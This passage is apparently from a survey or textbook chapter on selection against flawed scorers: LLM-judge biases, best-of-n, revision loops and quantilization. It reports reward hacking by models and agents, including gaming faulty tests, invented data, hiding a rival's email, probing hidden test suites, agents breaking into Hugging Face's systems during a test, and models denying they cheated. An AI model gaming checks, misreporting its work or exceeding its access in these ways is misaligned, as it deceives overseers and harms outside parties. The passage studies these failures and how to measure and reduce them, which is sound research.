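Language-model judges differ in whether they favor longer answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other. The share of verdicts for the long answer minus the share for the short one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. People often prefer longer answers too. In a test on spoken dialogue, *MTalk-Bench* (2025) reported a length preference of 17.3% for language-model judges and 12.9% for people, so only part of the judges' preference would count as an error relative to human judgment.

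Newer judges tend to mark down padded answers. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Padding the better of two answers made all five switch to the other one more often than chance would explain. Some of those switches may be justified, since padding makes an answer less clear. The order of the answers, which strongly affected earlier judges, hardly mattered. Emotional tone and citations had about as much effect as they did on judges from 2024. On pairs in which one answer was clearer than the other, padding and emotional rewriting lowered the 2026 judges' accuracy from 94–98% to 77–84%.

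Formatting had the largest effect in Soumik's tests. Four of the five judges strongly preferred answers with headings, bullet points and bold type to plain prose with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, they chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% on average. Two annotators are too few for a precise comparison, but the gap is large.

Judges may also favor their own wording. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge of answers to medical questions ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer, even without knowing who had written it. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed differences in wording by having ten models judge sets of story constraints that models had picked from a shared list. The preference disappeared in blind judging,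 though labeling a set as the judge's own work raised its score. In best-of-n, one model usually writes all the candidates, so authorship doesn't distinguish them, but the judge may still favor those that sound most like its own writing.

Reasoning before grading reduces some of these biases. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that judges that reasoned first were 5 to 12 percentage points more consistent on difficult chat questions when irrelevant cues changed. In Soumik's tests, step-by-step analysis lowered formatting bias from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so most of the bias remained. Judges are also vulnerable to text written to manipulate their verdicts.

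### Best-of-n with a judge

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested best-of-n selection with a judge that sees only a programming problem and a proposed program. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems and judged them itself, without running them. Hidden unit tests supplied the true reward. The share of chosen programs that the judge accepted exceeded the share that passed the tests by 20 points at n = 1 and by 59 points at n = 16, while the pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%. The extra samples therefore mainly increased the judge's approval, though this is not overoptimization as defined earlier, because true reward did not fall. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, the difference at n = 16 was still 38 points.

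In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found large gains on medical and scientific questions when judges graded answers against a list of criteria written for each question. The average gain over a single answer grew from 7.8 points at n = 4 to 17.2 at n = 40, and selection helped in all 32 combinations they tried. The criteria probably explain much of the difference from Zhou's result, because they specify what a good answer should contain. Few users supply such a list with their question. The final grader was also a language model, from the same family as one of the two judges, so the gains may partly reflect preferences that the judge and grader share.

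How much a judge helps also depends on the task. In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had ten judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters choose among ten answers. Selection helped most with following instructions and less with mathematics, where no judge reliably beat majority voting. On programming, it usually did worse than a single answer generated by taking the model's most probable word at each step.

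### Revising against the judge

A system can send the judge's comments on an answer back to the model and ask for a rewrite. This can apply more pressure per answer than best-of-n, because the model can use the comments to aim for a higher score. Best-of-n makes any answer at most n times as probable, but that limit doesn't apply to rewriting, which can produce text the model would almost never write from the original prompt.

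Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested this on 23 human-written college application essays. In each of five rounds, one copy of a model graded the essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and another copy rewrote it. The researchers ran the experiment with GPT-3.5 in both roles, then again with GPT-4. Both roles had a rubric covering grammar, depth, detail and style. Three human annotators graded every version with the same rubric, and no annotator saw two versions from the same series.

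With GPT-3.5, the judge and people gave the original essays about the same scores, but the judge scored the rewritten ones much higher than people did. Human scores fell in the last round while the judge's scores stayed high. Grammar was the only item where both scores kept rising. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still inflated, but human scores rose in the later rounds.

The researchers also varied how many earlier rounds each role could see. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores clearly diverged from human scores when both roles saw the same history, and diverged more when they shared three rounds instead of one. The gap was not statistically significant when one role saw more than the other, but with 23 essays per setting, the test could have missed a real gap. Pan and colleagues suggest that the two roles exploit the same misreadings of the rubric because they are the same model. That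 can't be the whole explanation, because a third copy of GPT-3.5, which saw one essay at a time without the conversation, gave scores close to the human ones.

*Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025) found that vague requests for improvement often stop helping or lower quality after a few turns, while specific requests reliably change what they target. Zhang and colleagues tested one round of specific feedback, in which the judge chose one to three improvements from a fixed list of eight and then explained them. Scores rose by 1.1 to 22.8 points in all eight settings, but the test could not show whether more rounds would lower them.

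Longer loops did less well in tests by Zhou, Xu and colleagues. Their systems revised an answer up to nine times and then had the judge pick a version. On each dataset, at least one simpler method did as well or better, either giving a single answer or choosing among ten independent ones. The researchers read more than 100 revisions and found that some judges gave high scores to wrong answers that were easy to follow. Other judges criticized minor points of style in correct answers, and some of the resulting rewrites were wrong.

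A judge can also decide whether to keep each rewrite. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) compared two revision loops, one that stops when the judge finds a rewrite worse and one that keeps revising unchecked. The checked loop won up to 72.5% of comparisons, and its advantage appeared only after the first couple of rounds. Such a check prevents only the declines that the judge can detect, so it still accepts any change that the judge overvalues.

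### What each remedy fixes

Like an extra test, a second judge helps if it makes different mistakes. In Zhou's programming test, three judges from two model families accepted 45%, 60% and 26% of the wrong programs. All three accepted 16% of the wrong programs, compared with the 7% expected if their errors were independent. Requiring unanimity therefore removes many errors, but those that remain convince every judge, and harder selection will favor them. Lukassen and colleagues found similar overlap between the 2026 judges and a newer kind of model that returns a probability for each verdict without writing any text. The same prompts tended to change the verdicts of both.

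Detailed rubrics help most when they are specific to the question. In Soumik's tests, a general five-point rubric did not significantly improve any judge on ordinary chatbot answers. On a harder set, where the worse answer is superficially appealing, it lowered Llama 3.3-70B's accuracy from 66.5% to 58.5%. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges still favored their own answers when grading by rubric. Zhang and colleagues' judges were more accurate in seven of eight settings when they checked one question-specific criterion per call instead of all of them at once.

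A fresh judge for the final evaluation can reveal score inflation caused by the revision conversation, as the third copy of GPT-3.5 did. It won't reveal a bias that both judges share, such as one toward bullet points. If developers use the fresh judge's scores to choose between revision loops, they start selecting for its errors too.

Spending more computation on judging has mixed results. Having the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders, and calling it a tie if the verdicts disagree, raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people by 4.7 points on ordinary chatbot answers. On Soumik's harder set, the same method made all five judges less accurate because it discarded correct verdicts. Step-by-step analysis raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on that set from 74% to 87%. But Zhang and colleagues often got more accurate verdicts when the judge gave its verdict before its critique,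 possibly because a mistaken critique misleads a weak judge.

Zhou found a much larger improvement from making the judge write down its own answer before using the candidate's. The test used wrong answers to arithmetic problems from a model trained to win the judge's approval. The judge accepted 72% of them when told to recompute the solution, but 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer first. A judge that solves the problem independently and accepts only matching answers can approve a wrong answer only by reaching the same wrong answer itself, so its false positive rate can't exceed its own error rate.

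The judge must therefore be able to solve the problem. In the best-of-16 programming test, committing to a solution first reduced the 8-billion-parameter judge's excess approval from 38 to 23 points. It raised the 1.7-billion-parameter judge's from 59 to 64, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong. The guarantee also applies only to answers that a program can match exactly, so it doesn't cover the essays and advice that developers most often need a judge for.

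## Longer reasoning and repeated attempts by agents

A reasoning model can search through several approaches within one answer, without a separate judge. In its trace, the text it writes before the final answer, it proposes an approach, checks it, drops it and tries another, then answers with the one it keeps. The model needs some standard for making that choice. In programming, the standard may be a set of tests that the model can run. Elsewhere it may be the wording of the request or the model's own guess about how someone will grade the answer.

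Suppose a programming problem has a visible test that expects the wrong output. A model that answers at once will probably write an ordinary solution and fail that test. A model that reasons longer may notice the failure, recheck its program and conclude that the test is wrong. It can then submit the correct program anyway, report the faulty test, or add a special case for that input so that every test passes. Researchers call the last choice *specification gaming* or reward hacking, meaning behavior that scores highly but that developers and users did not intend. The *exploit rate* is the share of runs in which this happens. Specification gaming differs from a wrong program passing weak tests by accident, because the model shapes its program to fit the test.

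### Why counting attempts gives no bound

Best-of-n with small n protects against rare bad answers because its n draws don't influence each other. Inside a trace, each attempt depends on the earlier ones. Let $p_k$ be the chance that attempt k is an exploit, given that none of the earlier attempts was. Then

$$\Pr(\text{at least one exploit in } n \text{ attempts}) = 1-\prod_{k=1}^{n}(1-p_k).$$

If the attempts are independent, every $p_k$ equals p, and the probability is at most np. But a model can learn from a failed attempt what the check looks for. Suppose the first attempt is an exploit 0.1% of the time, and each failure makes an exploit five times as likely on the next attempt:

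| Attempts | Chance of an exploit, independent attempts | Chance of an exploit, each failure raises it fivefold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 15% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 68% |

The numbers are invented, and the dependence could also be reversed if further thought led the model to reject a shortcut it had considered. The number of attempts alone therefore doesn't determine the size or direction of the shift.

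KL divergence doesn't help much either. A long trace is a single sample from the model, so n is 1 and the best-of-n formula gives a divergence of zero, however many options the model considered. An operator could instead compare the same model at low and high reasoning effort. If exploits rose from one answer in 10,000 at low effort to 30% at high effort, the divergence between the two settings would be at least 2.2 nats. Best-of-n would need more than 3,500 draws to cause the same increase, even with a scorer that always preferred exploits. But the operator would have to measure exploits at both settings to find this out, because the length of the trace doesn't predict it.

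### Exploit rates at low and high effort

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, made such a comparison in eight environments:

| Environment | What counts as an exploit |
|---|---|
| Programming, easy and hard (two environments) | Passing every visible test, including one that expects a wrong output |
| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose description is missing |
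| Sales | Reaching a quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Customer service | Withholding the rating link more often from hostile customers |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a rival assistant |
| Multiple choice, revealed score | Picking a wrong answer that the prompt says will score well |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Picking a harmful action that the prompt says will score well |

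Every frontier model tested exploited more than half of the environments at least some of the time. Grok 4 had the highest average exploitation rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest.

The researchers compared low and high reasoning effort in six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Low and high effort meant 2,480 and 16,000 reasoning tokens for the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the built-in settings for the others. All six had a higher average exploit rate at high effort, with the largest increases in OpenAI's models. The error bars overlapped for three of the six, so the researchers call the effect "weakly positive." If effort made no difference, all six would show an increase about once in 64 tries (more often if the models' results are related), so the effect is probably real but not large.

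Results also varied widely around the average. Every model exploited less with more effort in at least one environment. In the sales environment, the Claude models recorded fewer invalid sales when they reasoned for longer, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded more. With reasoning switched off, the two Claude models exploited at least as often as at any other setting. This fits the idea that some exploits are first impulses that a little reasoning corrects, while others require the planning that more reasoning allows.

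### The separate effect of training

The effort comparison does not change the model's weights, so to study training, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models. Each pair consisted of an earlier model and a version of it after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later version's exploit rate was higher, by 32% to 170% of the earlier version's rate. Averaged over models, the relative increase was 301% in the coding environments and 43% in the others, possibly because much of the training consisted of coding tasks.

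Three of the pairs mix the effect of training with the effect of reasoning at test time. DeepSeek V3, Mistral Medium 3 and Qwen 2.5 32B answer without a long reasoning trace, while their successors write one, so some of the difference could come from the extra reasoning. Some could also come from ability, since the earlier models sometimes made too little progress on the complicated tasks to reach an exploit. The cleanest comparison is OLMo-3-32B before and after its final training stages, because both versions reason at length. This pair also had the smallest increase, 32%. The researchers explain this by the earlier version's training data, which included answers written by two reasoning models and may have passed on their behavior. The small increase would also be consistent with longer reasoning causing part of the increase in the other pairs.

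*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found a much larger gap between DeepSeek models on multi-step tasks with tools. DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6%, compared with 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from the same base with reinforcement learning. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measured an increase of only 56% from V3 to the related model R1. Both studies found an increase over V3, but its size evidently depends on the tasks and the training recipe.

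### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Longer reasoning can also lower accuracy when there is no loophole to exploit. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks to look for this in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. The simplest starts with the statement that you have an apple and an orange and ends with the question of how many fruits you have, with up to five irrelevant pieces of mathematics or Python code in between. The correct answer is always 2.

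"Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute" varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled setup, the researchers asked for a particular reasoning budget. In the natural setup, they let the model decide how long to reason, sampled five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. With mathematical distractors, Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% accuracy to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer, in both setups. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors, but only in the natural setup. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, and with Python distractors it improved when given a larger budget. In the traces, models get distracted, consider the simple answer, then return to the distractors, apparently trying to use everything in the prompt.

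The other tasks brought out different problems:

- When the counting question resembled a famous paradox, o3 seemed to treat it as a hard problem. It did better with more distractors, which made the resemblance less obvious.
- In predicting students' grades, longer reasoning moved models from sensible assumptions toward plausible but misleading features of the data. A few worked examples in the prompt largely fixed this.
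- On logic puzzles with many interlocking clues, longer answers were less accurate, mainly in the natural setup.
- On questions about its own continuation, Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more of a wish for self-preservation when it reasoned for longer.

The controlled results are better evidence that length causes the errors. In the natural setup, a model may write more because it is already confused, and cutting the trace short might not help. This could explain DeepSeek-R1's steep decline. The researchers also designed these tasks to produce failures, and the same models stayed accurate with longer reasoning on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks. The errors arose without a scorer selecting answers, so they are not overoptimization. They still matter for setting a cap on effort, because the best length of reasoning can be short even without a scorer.

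### Shortcuts that need little reasoning

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that a model exploits a loophole when doing so is easier than solving the task. If more reasoning led to more exploits in general, one might instead expect exploiting answers to need the most thought. The paper's detection method, TRACE, cuts a model's reasoning short at various points, forces it to answer, and estimates the reward it would get. A model that relies on a shortcut can earn the reward early, even if it goes on to write a long and respectable-looking solution.

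TRACE measures the area under the curve of expected reward against the share of the trace the model has used. Suppose one model's expected reward climbs steadily to 0.9 over the first tenth of its trace and stays there. A second model's stays at zero for the first 80% of its trace, then climbs steadily to 0.9 at the end. The areas are about 0.86 and 0.09, although both models end with the same reward and may write equally long traces. In the researchers' tests, TRACE outperformed the best monitor that only read the traces by more than 65% in mathematics and more than 30% in coding.

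These tests included models trained on problems with planted loopholes, so the models had already learned the shortcut. Finding an unfamiliar loophole may take much more reasoning than using a known one. The two sets of results are also compatible for a simpler reason, which is that a longer trace gives a model more time to find whatever there is to find. Suppose that for each 1,000 tokens of reasoning a model finds an honest solution at rate h and an exploit at rate e, and stops at whichever comes first. After T thousand tokens, the chance that it has used an exploit is

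$$\frac{e}{e+h}\left(1-e^{-(e+h)T}\right),$$

where the e in the exponential's base is the usual constant 2.718. With an exploit rate of 0.02 and an honest rate of 0.2, going from 2,480 to 16,000 tokens raises the chance of an exploit from 3.8% to 8.8%. The proportion of exploits among finished answers stays at one in eleven. If the task has no honest solution, so that h is zero, the chance rises from 4.8% to 27%.

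In several of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' environments, a model can't find an honest way to get the full score by reasoning longer, because no honest program passes a faulty test and no valid set of sales reaches the quota. In their programming and data-entry environments, telling models what to do if a task was impossible sharply reduced exploits by OpenAI's models and Grok. It had little effect on the other models, or slightly increased their exploits.

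Thaman's results support the idea that exploits become more common when honest work gets harder. Harder versions of the same tasks kept the same loopholes but raised the median number of tool calls in an honest solution from 12 to 23. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, including from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The smallest rates deserve little weight because the paper describes about 60 scored steps per model in each family of tasks, too few to yield the rates of 0.4% or 0.5% it lists for some families.

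### Agents that retry against a score

An agent that can submit work, see the score and try again is searching over many rounds, guided by the score. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives an early account of what this can look like. METR, an independent evaluator, picked out runs by OpenAI's o3 with suspiciously high scores on a set of research tasks and found exploits among them. It then read every run on the three kinds of task involved and found many more attempted exploits, including many that had failed and so had not produced high scores. An agent with more attempts has more chances to make an exploit work, and a system that keeps the best-scoring run will return the run where it does.

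Newer models have used feedback more directly. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn the contents of a hidden test suite. Claude Opus 4.6 tried exploits in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of another benchmark. When developers blocked an easy shortcut, agents often looked for another route to the same answers. The most serious case was in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to do better on the test.

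Longer tasks also give agents more opportunities for exploits, but the number of steps alone doesn't explain the increase. If each step had a constant 1% chance of an exploit, the total chance would be 4.9% over five steps and 6.8% over seven. In Thaman's chained tasks, exploit rates instead stayed low for one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then leveled off. The fifth step is the first the grader checks against data the agent can't see. Thaman suggests that agents take more shortcuts once they can't verify their own work.

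Running many agents in parallel would restore independence if they couldn't see each other's work, but teams of agents often share it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested six frontier models in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents knew that the system would accept any work that passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. Most agents also copied a cheat labeled "rejected," and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. Rejecting an exploit keeps it out of the output, but if other agents can still read it, the next candidates may contain more exploits.

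Telling agents not to cheat helps, but not reliably. In METR's 2025 tests, which Rogero reprints, one task had an exploit rate of 80%. The rate didn't change when agents were asked not to cheat, and it rose to 95% when they were asked to use only methods the task's designer probably intended. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. Without a warning, 37.1% of successful runs involved cheating, so the success rate was 41.5% with those runs included and 26.1% without them. Stricter instructions reduced the overall rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but increased it for four models.

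Changing the environment worked better in Thaman's experiments. Restricting access to files, protecting the grading code and checking intermediate steps cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. These measures close the loopholes that developers know about, but a stronger agent may find others.

### The newest models

It is unclear whether stronger models exploit their scorers more often. Rogero cites two benchmarks on which they generally did, except for the GPT models on one and the Claude models on the other. On a third benchmark Rogero cites, stronger models did so less often. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that all five frontier models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

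The lowest recent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company launched on December 1, 2026. Its benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the fuller ranking, in which OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places out of 20:

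| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The differences between the top models are uncertain, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between the top and bottom models is far too wide to be chance. Faisal reports that Gray Swan paid for the tests and has written rules on conflicts of interest, but AI developers also pay the company for private evaluations. The low rates may reflect better training. They are a striking change for OpenAI, because Rogero reports that in June METR found GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than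 any other public model it had tested on its main set of software tasks. However, the two tests differ, and Thaman's results suggest that a low rate on ordinary tasks may rise on harder ones.

Selecting among runs can also turn a low rate of cheating per run into a much higher rate among the returned results. Suppose an operator runs an agent 16 times independently and returns the highest-scoring run. If runs with cheating always score highest, a rate of 0.8% per run becomes 12% of returned results, and a rate of 4.1% becomes 49%.

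## Choosing how hard to select

The simplest way to limit the harm from a flawed scorer is to draw fewer candidates. For the agent that cheats in 0.8% of its runs, returning the best of four runs instead of the best of 16 would cut cheating from 12% of returned results to about 3%. Drawing fewer candidates also takes less compute.

But a cap that suits one system can be wrong for another. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, compared best-of-256 with single answers on GSM8K's word problems. They used three small language models and two reward models, an older one called OASST and a newer one called Skywork. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

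| Language model | Best-of-256 with OASST | Best-of-256 with Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +4.2 | +23.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.5 | +15.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −1.5 | +3.1 |

With OASST, Qwen3.5-4B did best with no selection. Small values of n also give only coarse control, since going from one draw to two raises the average percentile of the returned answer from the 50th to the 67th. Several methods offer finer control, and others try to find the right setting from data.

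### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a general way to limit optimization by AI agents. A *q-quantilizer* ranks the possible actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q, weighting each action by how often a trusted source would take it. MIRI's summary of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives human behavior as an example of such a source. For a language model, the natural choice is the reference model, so a 0.01-quantilizer returns a random answer from the top 1% of that model's answers by proxy reward.

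Each answer in the top fraction q becomes 1/q times as probable, and the rest never appear. For any harm c(y) that is never negative, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c(y)] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[c(y)].$$

A 0.01-quantilizer therefore causes at most 100 times the reference model's expected harm, however bad the scorer is. No other rule with this guarantee has a higher average score. A rule with this guarantee can't make any answer more than 1/q times as probable as it is under the reference model, because all the harm might come from that answer. Within this limit, a rule gets the highest average score by giving the highest-scoring answers 1/q times their reference probability until the total reaches 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

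Best-of-n with n = 1/q has the same ceiling. The last two rows of this comparison use the earlier example in which one answer in 1,000 is bad but always scores highest:

| | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | Best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest increase in any answer's probability | 100 times | 100 times |
| KL divergence | 4.6 nats | 3.6 nats |
| Average percentile of the returned answer | 99.5% | 99.0% |
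| Chance of a bad answer | 10% | 9.5% |
| Expected true reward | 2.1 | 2.0 |

The quantilizer does slightly better here because it never returns an answer outside the top 1%, but it uses an extra nat of KL divergence. Quantilization gives the most proxy reward for a fixed limit on how much more likely rare answers can become, while the tilted distribution gives the most for a fixed KL divergence.

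Comments on *Explained simply quantilizers*, a post on the LessWrong forum, suggest two ways to build a quantilizer from a language model. The first is to estimate the score that marks the top fraction q, then draw answers until one beats it. This takes 1/q draws on average, but for q = 0.01 about 5% of requests would need more than 300, and the system has to estimate a new cutoff for every prompt. The second is to draw a fixed number of answers and pick at random from the best few. Picking from the top 10 of 100 makes no answer more than ten times as probable as it is in a single draw, and the returned answer is at the 94.6th percentile on average. Best-of-10 has the same tenfold limit and averages the 90.9th percentile with a tenth of the draws. One commenter calls plain best-of-n "almost as good" as a quantilizer, which seems right.

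The guarantee is only as good as the source of the actions. *When to use quantilization* gives the intuition that people who write down a goal may forget some possible failures but shouldn't leave out the mistakes they often make themselves. This is less reassuring when the source is a language model, whose frequent mistakes the reward model may also miss.

MIRI also notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Suppose an agent picks from the top eighth of actions in each of two decisions. A harm that arises only when both picks are in the top eighth becomes 64 times as likely, whereas quantilizing the pair as a single decision would limit the increase to a factor of eight. Blockwise selection weakens the protection that best-of-n provides in the same way.

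Picking at random from the top also doesn't help if all the top answers share a flaw. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), an agent can reach an honest state with a reward just under 1, or a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. Choosing between the two states at random halves the loss. But if nearly every action leads to the corrupt state, choosing at random among high-reward actions usually leads there. A quantilizer has this problem whenever the top 1% of answers are different wordings of one persuasive error.

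### Softer choices from the same candidates

Soft best-of-n is the smoothed rule described earlier, which picks among n answers with probability proportional to $e^{\beta\hat r}$. (Khalaf and colleagues write the strength β as λ, while *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* uses λ for 1/β, so a setting from one paper means the opposite in the other.) For the four answers about stale bread, the results are:

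| Strength β | Chance of the polished wrong answer | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 5.0 |
| 0.7 | 43% | 5.3 |
| 2 | 68% | 4.7 |
| Very large | 100% | 3.0 |

Softening the selection limits the loss from the wrong answer but doesn't identify it, so the wrong answer is still the most likely choice at every selection strength above zero. Picking two of the four answers at random and returning the higher-scoring one would give 5.5 with half the sampling.

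The benefit of softening depends on the scorer. Aminian and colleagues find that it reduces overoptimization mainly when the proxy reward is poor. Their bounds measure the scorer's error in a way that changes with β:

$$\varepsilon_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{\beta\,(r^*(y)-\hat r(y))^2}\right].$$

When β is near zero, this measure is close to the average squared error. As β grows, it approaches the squared error on the worst answer. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the scorer is exact except on one answer in 1,000, where it is off by 1. The measure is 0.001 near β = 0, 0.03 at β = 5 and 0.31 at β = 10. A scorer with a low average error can therefore be safe under weak selection but become unsafe as selection gets stronger.

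A stronger tilt also needs more draws, so an operator has to set n and β together. Khalaf and colleagues propose a simpler method, *Best-of-Poisson*, which has one setting, μ. The system draws a random number N from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, samples N + 1 answers and returns the highest-scoring one. The winner's percentile is below u only if the one guaranteed answer and all N others are below u, which has probability

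$$u\,\mathbb{E}[u^N] = u\,e^{-\mu(1-u)}.$$

Differentiating gives the density

$$(1+\mu u)\,e^{-\mu(1-u)}.$$

Apart from the slowly changing factor 1 + μu, this is an exponential in u, as is the tilted distribution when scores are evenly distributed. This similarity explains why the gap between the two at equal average proxy reward, mentioned earlier, is only 0.007 nats. The density is highest at u = 1, where it equals μ + 1, the average number of draws, so no answer's probability increases by more than that factor.

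This closeness is only a weak reason to prefer Best-of-Poisson, because the same calculation for ordinary best-of-n gives a gap of at most about 0.023 nats, at n = 3, and under 0.005 at n = 10. The practical advantage of Best-of-Poisson is that μ can take any positive value, so an operator can choose an average of 1.5 draws, for example. With either method, the operator still needs some other way to find the best setting.

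### Finding the peak with HedgeTune

HedgeTune, from the same paper by Khalaf and colleagues, looks for the hacking threshold using a set of answers whose true reward is known:

1. Sample answers from the reference model and obtain a proxy score and a true reward for each.
2. Replace each proxy score with its percentile u.
3. Estimate Q(u), the average true reward at percentile u.
4. Write the expected true reward as a function of the selection strength, and solve for the point where its derivative is zero.
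5. For best-of-n, round the solution to a whole number.

Best-of-n gives percentile u the weight $n u^{n-1}$. Differentiating that weight with respect to n gives the condition

$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1+n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0.$$

The factor 1 + n log u is negative below the percentile $e^{-1/n}$ and positive above it, so a small increase in n moves probability from answers below that point to answers above it. At n = 10, the dividing point is the 90.5th percentile. The condition holds when the gain from the higher-scoring answers equals the loss on the others.

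Khalaf and colleagues illustrate this with a true reward proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$, scaled to peak at 1. Quality rises up to the 92nd percentile, then drops to zero at the very top. The expected true reward of best-of-n is proportional to

$$\frac{n}{(n+12)(n+13)},$$

which is highest at $n = \sqrt{156}$, or about 12.5. Best-of-12 and best-of-13 both achieve 0.68, compared with 0.19 for a single answer and 0.27 for best-of-100.

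A zero derivative can mark a low point of Q or one of several peaks. For best-of-n, an easy safeguard is to calculate the expected true reward at every n from the same pool of answers and choose the n where it is highest.

Lack of data is a harder problem. Suppose experts mark 1,000 answers to one prompt. Only ten of them are in the top 1% by proxy score, but best-of-100 returns an answer from the top 1% of possible answers 63% of the time, so most of the estimate for n = 100 would depend on those ten marks.

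### Two tests of hedging

In their first experiment, Khalaf and colleagues built a scorer with a known fault. A 1.4-billion-parameter language model wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, and a reward model's scores stood in for true quality. The faulty scorer copied those scores except at the top, where it gave better summaries lower scores. The researchers defined true reward as the chance that the chosen summary was at least 10% better than a random one. When the fault affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n at its best strength achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from around n = 50. A fault in a small share of answers can therefore matter at modest n. But the test favored hedging, because the researchers put the errors exactly where gentler selection avoids them.

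The second experiment used trained proxies. Another 1.4-billion-parameter model had written 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and a reward model from AlpacaFarm, trained on human preferences, supplied the gold scores. The researchers trained 44-million-parameter proxies on sets of 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with either exact labels or 25% label noise, and used them to score the answers to 800 prompts.

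In some runs, the gold score rose and then fell as n grew, and this pattern was clearer with noisy labels and with fewer comparisons. Soft best-of-n with a well-chosen β reached the same peak as best-of-n, then stayed almost level as n grew. Softening therefore protects an operator who draws too many answers, but an operator who knows the right n can get the same quality from ordinary best-of-n with less computation. In other runs, the gold score fell from the start, so the best choice was no selection. In a few, it fell or stayed flat at small and medium n, then rose suddenly at large n.

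These results show that good settings often exist. They are weaker evidence that developers could find those settings in practice, because the researchers had a gold score for every answer.

### Estimating the value of n from logged answers

A deployed system usually has much less information, perhaps a single answer to each prompt and a record of whether it solved the user's problem. Schweisthal and colleagues show how to estimate the true reward of best-of-n from these logs without running best-of-n on users.

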